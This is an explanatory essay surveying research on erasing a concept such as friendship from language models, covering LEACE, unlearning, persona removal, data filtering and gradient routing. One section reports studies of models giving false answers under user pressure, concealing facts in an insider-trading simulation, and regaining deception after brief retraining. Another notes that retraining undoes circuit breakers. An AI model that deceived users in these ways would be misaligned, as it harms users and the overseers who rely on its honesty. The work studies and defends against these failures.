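Training a large model is expensive, so a developer who wants one without social concepts might try to delete them from an ordinary model. Researchers have mostly tested removal methods on targets such as parts of speech, knowledge of dangerous biology, or a tendency to flatter users, and nobody seems to have tried to remove the concept of friendship.

### Making the averages equal

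Concept erasure that removes one probe direction after another, as Jiang's did, can remove far more than the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that erases a concept in one step. In BERT, an early language model, 20 rounds of an iterative method removed 360 dimensions and still left some information about words' parts of speech, while LEACE removed 17 and left none that a linear classifier could use.

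The formula depends on a theorem. Let *X* be the model's activations for a story and *Z* a label, either "friends" or "strangers". No linear classifier can beat a constant guess at *Z* exactly when the two groups have the same mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=\text{friends}]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=\text{strangers}]$$

A classifier "beats" a constant guess here if it has a lower average loss, for any convex loss function, including the one that ordinary probes minimise. One half of the proof follows from convexity, which means that a linear classifier's average loss over a group is never lower than its loss at the group's mean. If the two groups share a mean, the classifier would do at least as well by giving every story the answer it gives at that mean, which is a constant guess.

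LEACE equalises the means with

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. *P* picks out the part that correlates with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from the original activation. Among linear edits that equalise the means, this one changes the activations least.

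Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 for friends and −1 for strangers. The second represents the emotional tone of a meeting, which varies more between friends because their meetings can be both more pleasant and more unpleasant. The four cases below are equally common.

| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (0, 3) and (0, −3) |
| Strangers | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

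The two activations are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets the first to zero. Both groups now average (0, 0), and a linear probe trained on the result gives every pair a 50 percent chance of being friends. But the groups still differ in spread, with all the strangers inside a circle of radius 2 around the origin and all the friends outside it. Even a linear rule that calls a pair friends when the second activation is above 2 gets three of the four cases right. The theorem allows this because it concerns the loss, not the share of correct answers.

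A transformer can draw curved boundaries too, since its MLP steps are nonlinear. Two neurons are enough here:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-2)$$

The sum is 1 for friends and 0 for strangers, so a later layer could rebuild the direction that LEACE removed. A given network may not have neurons with these weights, but further training could create them. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless developers know in detail how the data was generated.

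They therefore also tried *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer, so that a direction rebuilt by one layer is removed before it reaches the next. When they scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions instead left the loss at 0.69. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get by predicting each token from its frequency alone. Fewer predictions depend on friendship than on the difference between nouns and verbs, so scrubbing friendship should do less damage. But Belrose and colleagues did not test narrow concepts, and they left open whether a model trained with scrubbing in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

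### Deleting directions and features

LEACE has to run alongside the model, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out. A developer can make an ablation permanent by editing every weight matrix *M* that writes to the residual stream:

$$M'=(I-\hat v\hat v^{\top})M$$

Here *v̂* is the friendship direction, scaled to length 1. After the edit, no part of the network can write along *v̂*, but the model may represent the concept elsewhere or recover it. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Lo, Cohen and Barez in which models that had lost a concept quickly learned to represent it again, using neurons with similar meanings.

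Sparse autoencoders can help choose what to delete, but the results are unreliable. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adapted an autoencoder-guided method to stop two models from endorsing users' false beliefs under pressure. The share of deceptive answers fell from 50.4 to 29.0 percent in one model but rose from 66.6 to 87.1 percent in the other. The method specifies which activations to disturb but not how the model should answer instead.

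### Raising the loss on a forget set

Most unlearning methods train the model further on two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* contains examples of what the developer wants to keep. A common objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\big[-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big]$$

where θ stands for the weights and λ for the importance of the retain set. Training raises the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set. Nothing in the objective refers to a concept. If the forget set consists of stories about friends, a model can satisfy it by predicting those stories badly, whatever it still represents.

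It may be easiest to disconnect the concept from the output. Suppose part of the network computes a friendship score *f* from weights *w*, and a later part multiplies it by a number *g* before using it:

$$y=g\,f_w(x),\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w}=g\,\frac{\partial f_w}{\partial w}$$

If training drives *g* to zero, friendship no longer affects the output and the loss rises. But the gradient for *w* is then also zero, so further unlearning doesn't change the friendship score. Retraining only has to restore *g* for friendship to affect the output again. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that unlearning fails so often for roughly this reason.

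Researchers test whether a model still has a hidden ability after unlearning by retraining it briefly and measuring how much of the ability returns. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models that had unlearned dangerous biology or cybersecurity often returned to nearly their original accuracy. Retraining on one of the two subjects also restored some of the other, while retraining on unrelated material restored neither. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a new method slowed the recovery of hazardous biology knowledge, but accuracy still reached 58.4 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for a simpler method.

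Recovery after retraining does not always show that a model had a hidden ability. One model in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) regained 17 points on the removed subject, but its accuracy on general questions also rose from 26 to 55 percent. Unlearning had broken the whole model, and retraining partly repaired it. Quick recovery can also come from related knowledge, as in Marosi and Antal's chess models.

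A better test is to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the removed data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) did this with a set of questions and answers. The model that had never seen the removed answers reproduced few of them throughout retraining, while unlearned models recovered them to varying degrees. With one version of the paper's new method, recovery stayed close to that of the model that had never seen the answers. Isolated answers are a favourable case for unlearning because a model can't easily work them out from related knowledge, but it might be able to rebuild the concept of friendship that way.

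### Unlearning a persona

Two papers from September 2026 deal with targets much closer to social concepts. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from adopting five personas on request: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and persona, they collected 400 pairs of answers. In each pair, the model answered a question once in the unwanted persona and once in a desirable counterpart, such as "honest and supportive" for sycophantic.

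Their method, PACE, averages the difference between the paired answers' activations to get a persona direction *v̂*. It then trains the model so that a prompt asking for the persona produces activations less far along that direction:

$$L_{\text{erase}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat v^{\top}h_i-s_i+m\big)$$

Here *hᵢ* is the activation just before the model answers question *i* in the persona, and *sᵢ* is the original model's position along *v̂* when it is asked for the counterpart. The loss reaches zero once the position of *hᵢ* along *v̂* is below *sᵢ* by a margin *m*, so training does not push the model further than that. A second term keeps the rest of the activation pointing the same way as it does for the counterpart.

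Another language model scored the answers to new questions and instructions, with 100 meaning no trace of the persona. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores ranged from 4 to 64 across personas before removal and from 94 to 100 after. Sycophancy was harder to remove from Gemma-4-31B, where the score rose from 0 to only 53. Simpler methods often failed. One reduced the impolite model's ability to reproduce its old rude answers by more than half, but the model was still rude in other words. Two others scored about 75 for removing rudeness, but the scorer could assess only 19 of 250 answers for one and 3 of 250 for the other because the rest were gibberish.

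PACE also lowered Llama's average on tests of general ability from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 66.1, and removing rudeness lowered its score for following instructions by 10.5 points. The edited model sometimes avoided the question. When a user asked whether to take a variable-rate mortgage because a friend had recommended it, the edited Llama replied that it couldn't advise doing so, offered general information, and got full marks for avoiding sycophancy.

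Li and colleagues tested whether the removed personas could be brought back. When another model rewrote the prompt up to five times to try to restore the persona, the sycophancy score dropped from 99.5 to 75.5, while the rudeness score stayed at 100. Rudeness also remained suppressed in four other languages. They did not test whether later training would restore any of the personas. They were removing a way of behaving, so an edited model may still be able to describe a sycophant well. That knowledge would still be a problem for Kumar and Garrabrant, who are concerned with what a system knows about people.

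### Unlearning deception

To separate what the model knew from how it behaved, Tang and Khanna included an example in the forget set only if the model told the truth when asked neutrally and said something false under pressure. Most examples used a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that told the model to keep the user happy by agreeing, followed by a question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Others gave the model a role with a reason to lie, such as spokesperson for a drug company. This produced 2,760 examples for QwQ-32B and 1,359 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size.

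They compared three main approaches. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the deceptive answers less likely, with a limit on how strongly it penalises them. Counterfactual distillation trains the model to give its own neutral answer under pressure. Their own method, PACT, uses the same honest answers but begins the model's written reasoning with a note that there is pressure and that it will not change the answer. PACT also trains on harmless uses of system prompts, including requests to keep secrets. In the table, each pair of figures gives QwQ first and R1 second.

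| | Deceptive answers (%) | Secrets kept, out of 30 | System-prompt instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6 / 50.4 | 27 / 28 | 94.2 / 82.4 |
| NPO | 2.5 / 25.0 | 18 / 25 | 96.6 / 82.6 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 0.7 / 2.5 | 2 / 2 | 74.8 / 54.8 |
| PACT | 1.0 / 2.5 | 28 / 25 | 93.6 / 81.4 |

Counterfactual distillation nearly eliminated deception and hardly changed scores on mathematics and general knowledge. But the model also learned to ignore its system prompt, which Tang and Khanna call *context blindness*. When asked to play a friend who knew about a surprise, it often dropped the role and listed the surprise among the possibilities. A developer who ran only the usual ability tests would have missed this problem.

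PACT avoided most of the damage, but it made both models defer to users less often. When the user suggested the correct answer to a question the model couldn't answer by itself, the original QwQ agreed 82 percent of the time and the edited one 30 percent. In such cases, the model can't distinguish a correct suggestion from a false one. The training also transferred unevenly. Counterfactual distillation, the method used for these tests, only halved the lies models told while playing a role when the questions were new, and it did not reduce concealment in a simulation of insider trading.

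The improvement disappeared after the models edited with PACT were retrained on ten deceptive examples. By an automatic count, they then gave deceptive answers to between 59 and 79 percent of test questions, close to or above the original rates of 71 and 63 percent. The same amount of retraining taught the original models to deceive on only 44 and 31 percent of the questions they had previously answered honestly, so the edited models were mostly recovering an old behaviour instead of learning a new one. Ordinary retraining on honest answers did not bring the deception back in the distilled models.

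Probes on the distilled models suggest why. The models still recognised when someone wanted them to lie, and the probes could still distinguish a pressured prompt from a neutral one with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent before the edit. In early layers, the direction for pressure had hardly changed. Near the end of the network, the activations had moved to the opposite side of that direction, and a little retraining could move them back.

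### Trying to make removal last

One defence is to rehearse the recovery during unlearning. Sondej and colleagues' method, MUDMAN, trains a copy of the model on the forget set, which wakes up dormant abilities, and then calculates from the copy how to change the original. Each proposed change also has to pass a test, which they call disruption masking. If *g*ᵤ is the change to one weight that would help unlearning and *g*ᵣ is the change that would help on the retain set, the method uses

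$$g=\begin{cases}g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

MUDMAN therefore leaves a weight unchanged if changing it would hurt the abilities the developer wants to keep. It also rescales the changes, because unlearning otherwise slows down as they shrink. MUDMAN resisted retraining 40 percent better than TAR, an earlier method that also simulates retraining during unlearning. The comparison used a simplified version of TAR and models with at most 1 billion parameters, and the knowledge to be removed was Python programming and hazardous biology. Sondej and colleagues tested recovery only by retraining.

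Masking would probably be less useful for removing the concept of friendship. Python code and encyclopedia articles rely on fairly different abilities, which means many weights can change without making the model worse at the articles. But stories about friends and stories about colleagues rely on many of the same abilities, so the mask would protect the weights they share, and much of the concept along with them.

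Tang and Khanna added rehearsal to counterfactual distillation. After retraining on ten deceptive examples, deception stayed at 4 percent in QwQ and 11 percent in R1, but after 25 examples it reached 86 percent in QwQ. Rehearsal also made context blindness worse. QwQ followed 71 percent of system-prompt instructions with rehearsal, compared with 89 percent when trained on the same examples without it.

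*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a more drastic method, which first makes a model unlearn an ability and then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The new model relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did. The paper explains this by comparing two models trained to match the outputs of a third that lacked the ability. After training, the two gave similar outputs, but the one that had started with the ability relearned it easily because the ability was still hidden in it. The one that had started from random weights did not relearn it easily, because it had no hidden ability to recover.

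A second model trained to imitate the unlearned model's outputs could still learn the concept of friendship from them. If those outputs include believable stories about neighbours, debts and funerals, the second model can learn from them who helps whom. Imitation also requires training that second model, and a developer willing to do so could consider filtering the training data instead.

### What would go with friendship

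A model that lost friendship would probably lose some of its grasp of betrayal, since betrayal requires a bond to break. Cooperation should survive better, because companies and countries cooperate without being friends. Loyalty is somewhere in between. The geometry gives a rough idea of the cost. If the directions for friendship and loyalty, each of length 1, have an overlap of 0.6, deleting friendship shortens the loyalty direction to

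$$\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$$

Loyalty would still be readable. But many directions had to be removed from Jiang's networks before a concept was gone, and removing each further direction can also erase more of the neighbouring concepts.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that part of this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. Suppose 90 percent of friends in the training stories are loyal to each other, and 30 percent of other pairs are. Let *m*₁ be the mean activation for loyal pairs and *m*₀ the mean for disloyal ones. If friendship made no difference to the mean once loyalty was known, the means for friends and for other pairs would differ by

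$$(0.9-0.3)(m_1-m_0)$$

LEACE makes this difference zero, which forces *m*₁ and *m*₀ to be equal, so no linear classifier can read loyalty either. A developer who wants to keep loyalty readable therefore has to accept that friendship will remain readable among equally loyal pairs. He and colleagues offer a variant of LEACE that removes the differences within each level of loyalty. This variant keeps loyalty, but friendship can then be guessed from it. With these figures, loyalty alone would rank a random pair of friends above a random pair who aren't friends 80 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

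The conflict occurs in real data. In a study of chest X-rays, He and colleagues applied LEACE to the images' representations to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The tubes seemed well hidden across all patients, but a classifier could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis. Belrose and colleagues had found something similar when they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap in accuracy between women and men of the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Neither experiment concerned concepts of relationships, and nonlinear methods might do better.

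Training can protect a neighbouring behaviour if the developer supplies examples of it. When PACT omitted training on harmless system prompts, QwQ kept only 9 of 30 secrets and R1 kept 6. Li and colleagues removed sycophancy from Llama 3.1 8B while its score for being honest and supportive fell only from 71.9 to 71.1, because every unwanted answer was paired with a desirable one. But the developer has to think of each neighbouring behaviour in advance. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, 14 of the 16 models that recovered noticeably either had lost much else along with their target or had damage mainly to other knowledge.

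Preserving related concepts is harder when developers want to remove a concept rather than a behaviour. A model can stop flattering people and still know what flattery is, so training it on examples of honest support doesn't undo the edit. But if developers want to remove the concept of friendship, the examples they use to preserve loyalty, betrayal and cooperation would contain a lot of evidence about it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that models may rebuild a removed ability by recombining harmless knowledge that they kept. Each related concept that developers preserve therefore gives the model more material for rebuilding the concept of friendship.

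## Keeping a concept out during training

Unlearning often leaves traces of a concept that brief retraining can revive. A developer can try to avoid this by training the model from the start on text that doesn't teach the concept. This data filtering has worked well for medicine and dangerous biology. Friendship would be harder to filter out because it comes up in text on almost any subject, often without the word "friend".

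### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce language models that knew biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models have too little dangerous knowledge to measure. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared two kinds of filter. *Document filtering* discards every page that a classifier labels as medical, while *token filtering* keeps the page and withholds only its medical words and phrases.

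They tried two versions of token filtering. With *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but training never scores its predictions of them, much as Marosi and Antal never scored replies to check. With *removal*, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the token.

To measure the effect, they compared each filtered model with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally well. If a filtered model trained with compute *C* reaches a loss of *L* on medical text, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with compute *C*₀(*L*), the slowdown is

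$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

For the largest models, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The researchers increased model size and training text together, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as a 20-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text would. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters would.

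Document filtering did worse because small amounts of medical text appear on most pages. About 77 percent of the pages contained medical tokens, but the document classifier labelled only 18 percent as medical, so the filter left some medical text in most of the pages it kept. It also removed useful text, since about half the tokens on the discarded pages weren't medical.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. It also made the models' free-form answers to common health questions 10 to 20 times less correct. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model answered that a cold involves temperatures below 10°C. It still used the word "cold" but had lost its meaning as an illness. A model trained without friendship might similarly learn "friend" only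 as the label of a button on a website.

When asked how adults get botulism, another model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Rathi and Radford had deliberately left psychology, psychiatry and childcare out of their definition of medicine, so the models could still learn about people from those subjects. Their experiment therefore removed little of the knowledge that worries Kumar and Garrabrant.

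Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40 percent of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this also made the models worse at everything else.

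### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered whole documents at a larger scale. They tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. The stronger of two filters discarded any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter sent suspicious documents in the final stage to a classifier, which let about half of them through. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training.

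The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge, but their accuracy on questions about dangerous biology was near chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. The researchers took care over these tests because always choosing the longest answer got 46 percent of the original multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

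The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models with safeguards added after training, which in earlier work had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' dangerous knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations when it processes harmful text.

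Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their largest model with token removal needed about 13 times as much medical text as a model that had unlearned medicine after training.

O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of good training data to be an attacker's main obstacle. They cite an estimate that their benchmark and its documents, together with similar material on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Someone who wanted to teach a model about friendship could just use a shelf of novels. The same resistance to retraining would therefore give much less protection in that case.

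The researchers also added false information about dangerous biology to try to make the true facts harder to learn. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. They suspect that even false text helped the models guess the answers because it sounded like biology. A developer who made stories about friends misleading instead of deleting them could have the same problem.

Anthropic's study had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about harmful uses of science fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would give 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

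$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss. The unfiltered model had learned little about weapons, so filtering could cause only a small absolute drop in that knowledge.

They tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and a large model following written instructions performed best. But when they used it to double-check another filter's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents. A classifier that easily recognises friendship in stories written to test it could likewise fail on real letters and forum posts.

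Some companies already filter the training data of released models. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Such a filter has a clear target, and so would Skladany's proposed ban on behavioural economics, since research in that field uses terms such as "loss aversion".

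### Bringing the knowledge back in a prompt

Filtering training data limits what a model learns during training, but users can supply the missing information later. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts but well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt. In an online post, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

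Rathi and Radford's models were less able than O'Brien and colleagues' models to use information they were given. They could repeat medical words from a question but nearly always misused them. This difference may be partly due to the studies' different tests, but what each study removed is also a plausible cause. O'Brien and colleagues removed a specialised part of biology and left the rest, so their models could understand an abstract. Rathi and Radford removed most of medicine, including the basic ideas a model would need to understand a medical explanation.

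A model without a concept of friendship would probably be more like the models in *Deep Ignorance* if it still had concepts of promises, visits and grief. A short explanation in the prompt might then be enough for it to use the idea. An assistant with access to someone's email might even work out the concept without an explanation, from evidence of who answers at midnight, who lends money and who keeps a secret.

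### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A developer may want a model to refuse questions about a subject it was never taught, which requires the model to recognise the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. On new questions, the model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

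Their explanation is that the model with token removal only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In support of this, linear probes could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models' activations as in an unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But in small models with token filtering, probes were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

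Such a result could mislead researchers looking for social concepts. In a filtered model, a probe might separate stories about friends from other stories because the friendship stories contain unfamiliar words. The role-swap stories about Ana's secret would guard against this, because both versions use the same words.

Refusal would also be harder to teach for friendship than for medicine. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford point out that toxic writing uses words the model has seen in harmless contexts, so the model can't recognise it by unfamiliar words. Writing about friendship can also use only ordinary words, as in "She drove all night to sit by his bed."

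O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. The concept of friendship doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a kind of knowledge but the evidence for it isn't confined to a small part of the data.

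### Confining a capability to removable parts

Filtering requires a developer to find nearly all the relevant text. *Gradient routing* tries to make do with fewer labels by controlling where in the network the model learns. In ordinary training, the program works backwards through the network to calculate how each number affected the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each step of this calculation by a weight α that depends on the training example:

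$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here *v* is a number inside the network, and the sum covers every later number *u* computed directly from *v*. The tildes mark the altered calculation. If every α is 1, training is ordinary. If α is 0, the example can't change the network through that connection. A developer can therefore let text about one subject change only a chosen part of the network, and delete that part after training.

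In one experiment, researchers restricted what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had given those words no special treatment. They call this effect *absorption*. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, training on related text tends to strengthen the same part, even when that text is unlabelled.

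Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much absorption helps when labels are missing. They reserved a small part of each layer for the subject they wanted to remove and treated each kind of text differently:

| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | The whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved part learns |
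| Labelled as something else | The program switches off the reserved part, and the rest learns |
| Unlabelled | The whole network makes the prediction and learns |

They first tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Less than 1 percent of what the unlabelled text could have taught had leaked into the rest of the network.

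They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method removed more biology than either a filter that discarded only the biology articles or a broader one that also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It made training about 5 percent less efficient. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology, as did a model trained with the broader filter. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50.

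Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea so that developers could switch several subjects on or off separately. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP step. The output of the step is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where *E*₁ is the general part, which is always on, and each other *E*ᵢ is a module for one subject. Setting *m*ᵢ to 0 switches that module off. Text about virology always trains the virology module, but trains the general part only some of the time.

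Tests of GRAM covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a subject's module had nearly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training text. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM kept the subject out much better than filtering did. With the module switched off, the model predicted text about the subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for filtering, which let through all the unlabelled text.

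In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the missing subject. But in a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues write that larger filtered models were still better at the missing subjects in absolute terms. So a large filtered model may know more about an excluded subject than a small model trained on it.

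The experiment closest to removing a social concept used two million children's stories, each with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues filtered out stories about a deadline or time limit. A model trained on the rest predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 65 percent of the way through its training. When the topic was switched off with GRAM instead, the figure was 61 percent. By the same kind of measure, Rathi and Radford's largest model was equivalent to an ordinary model trained with about 0.014 percent of the compute.

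Much of this difference comes from how the researchers ran the tests. Rathi and Radford used models up to 70 times larger and tried to score only the medical tokens, whereas most words in a story about a deadline have nothing to do with the deadline. Even so, a children's story about a deadline shares its characters, feelings and plot with stories on other topics, so a model can still learn plenty about a topic from the stories that remain after that topic is removed. The same would be true of friendship, which also appears in stories on many of the other topics.

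Absorption could both help and hurt an attempt to isolate friendship. If developers routed stories that use the word "friend" to a module, the module might also absorb stories of devotion that never use the word. But it could absorb loyalty, trust and grief too, much as the entry for California absorbed Oregon, and deleting the module would then remove more than the developers intended. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its released models.

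### How widely friendship is spread

The friendship feature that Neuronpedia lists for Gemma-2-2B gives a rough idea of how much text a filter would have to examine. It is active on 0.284 percent of tokens. If those tokens were spread evenly and independently, the chance that a passage of *n* tokens contained at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.00284)^n$$

This gives about 31 percent for passages of 128 tokens, or roughly a paragraph, and 95 percent for passages of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages. But real text is clustered. A letter to an old friend may activate the feature many times and a repair manual never. If active tokens come in bursts of *b*, there are only 1/*b* as many places where a burst can begin, and the chance is roughly

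$$1-\left(1-\frac{0.00284}{b}\right)^n$$

| How active tokens are arranged | Share of 128-token passages | Share of 1,024-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 31% | 95% |
| In bursts of 5 | 7% | 44% |
| In bursts of 20 | 2% | 14% |

The burst sizes are only illustrations, but the true shares are certainly lower than the even-spread figures. The estimate also measures the spread of the word "friend" better than the spread of friendship itself. The feature seems to track the word, so it would miss many passages in which two people act as friends and nobody mentions it, which would make the estimate too low.

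Medicine is also widespread, though Rathi and Radford's educational pages probably contained more of it than most text does. Medicine was easier to filter because words like "catheter" and "leishmaniasis" reveal the subject wherever they appear. A story about a friend's illness could lose every medical word and still describe who visited, who stayed away and who was hurt by it. News reports and office emails contain similar evidence about whom people trust.

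A friendship filter would also need good labels. Rathi and Radford got their medical labels from a sparse autoencoder for a larger Gemma model. They chose about 600 features with medical descriptions and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, and trained a small classifier on these labels. If the features chosen for friendship responded only to the word, the labels would miss passages that describe friendship without naming it.

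A partial remedy would be to have a language model read each passage and judge whether the events depend on a friendship. Rathi and Radford's classifiers were only slightly worse when a language model labelled whole sentences or documents instead of single tokens. But removing the tokens the model marked might remove most of the plot, because the friendship is why Ana drives all night.

### How much the missed text could teach

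Even a very good filter misses some text, and models can learn from small amounts of it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which contained a few words of French. Rathi and Radford recall that the model still learned some basic French, which users could bring out with a suitable prompt. One page included an English speaker quoting a French sentence, and a filter that kept or discarded whole pages by language would have kept that page.

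Suppose developers train a model on 10 trillion tokens, and 0.284 percent of them relate to friendship. A filter that catches 99 percent of these would still miss

$$10^{13}\times 0.00284\times 0.01\approx 284\text{ million tokens}$$

That is nearly as many as the 300 million tokens with which O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge. The same number of tokens may have a different effect when they are scattered leaks rather than concentrated retraining. But each missed token would come with surrounding text, which might reveal more about the friendship than the token does.

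Researchers disagree about whether the examples a filter misses matter more as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that their filters became more effective with model size, even though the classifiers were imperfect. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted training data, in which the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed examples behave the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend could reverse once models are large enough to learn a capability from the few examples that remain. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is very small by present standards.

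Even if no text about friendship leaked into the training data, a model might infer the concept from what the remaining text shows about families, colleagues and neighbours. Text that never mentions catheters gives a model little from which to work out what a catheter does.

### An experiment with friendship

None of these studies withheld text about feelings, mental states or relationships, or trained a language model only on data that wasn't about people. The case for applying their results to social concepts is therefore still an analogy. Researchers could test it directly at modest cost, since Roland and colleagues' story models had only 26 million parameters. They could train models of several sizes on each of four collections of text:

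- ordinary text, including fiction and letters;
- the same text without any passage that depends on a friendship, whether or not the word appears;
- ordinary text with an equal amount removed at random, to show the effect of simply having less to learn from;
- computer code, formal proofs and scientific measurements, without comments, names or other text about people.

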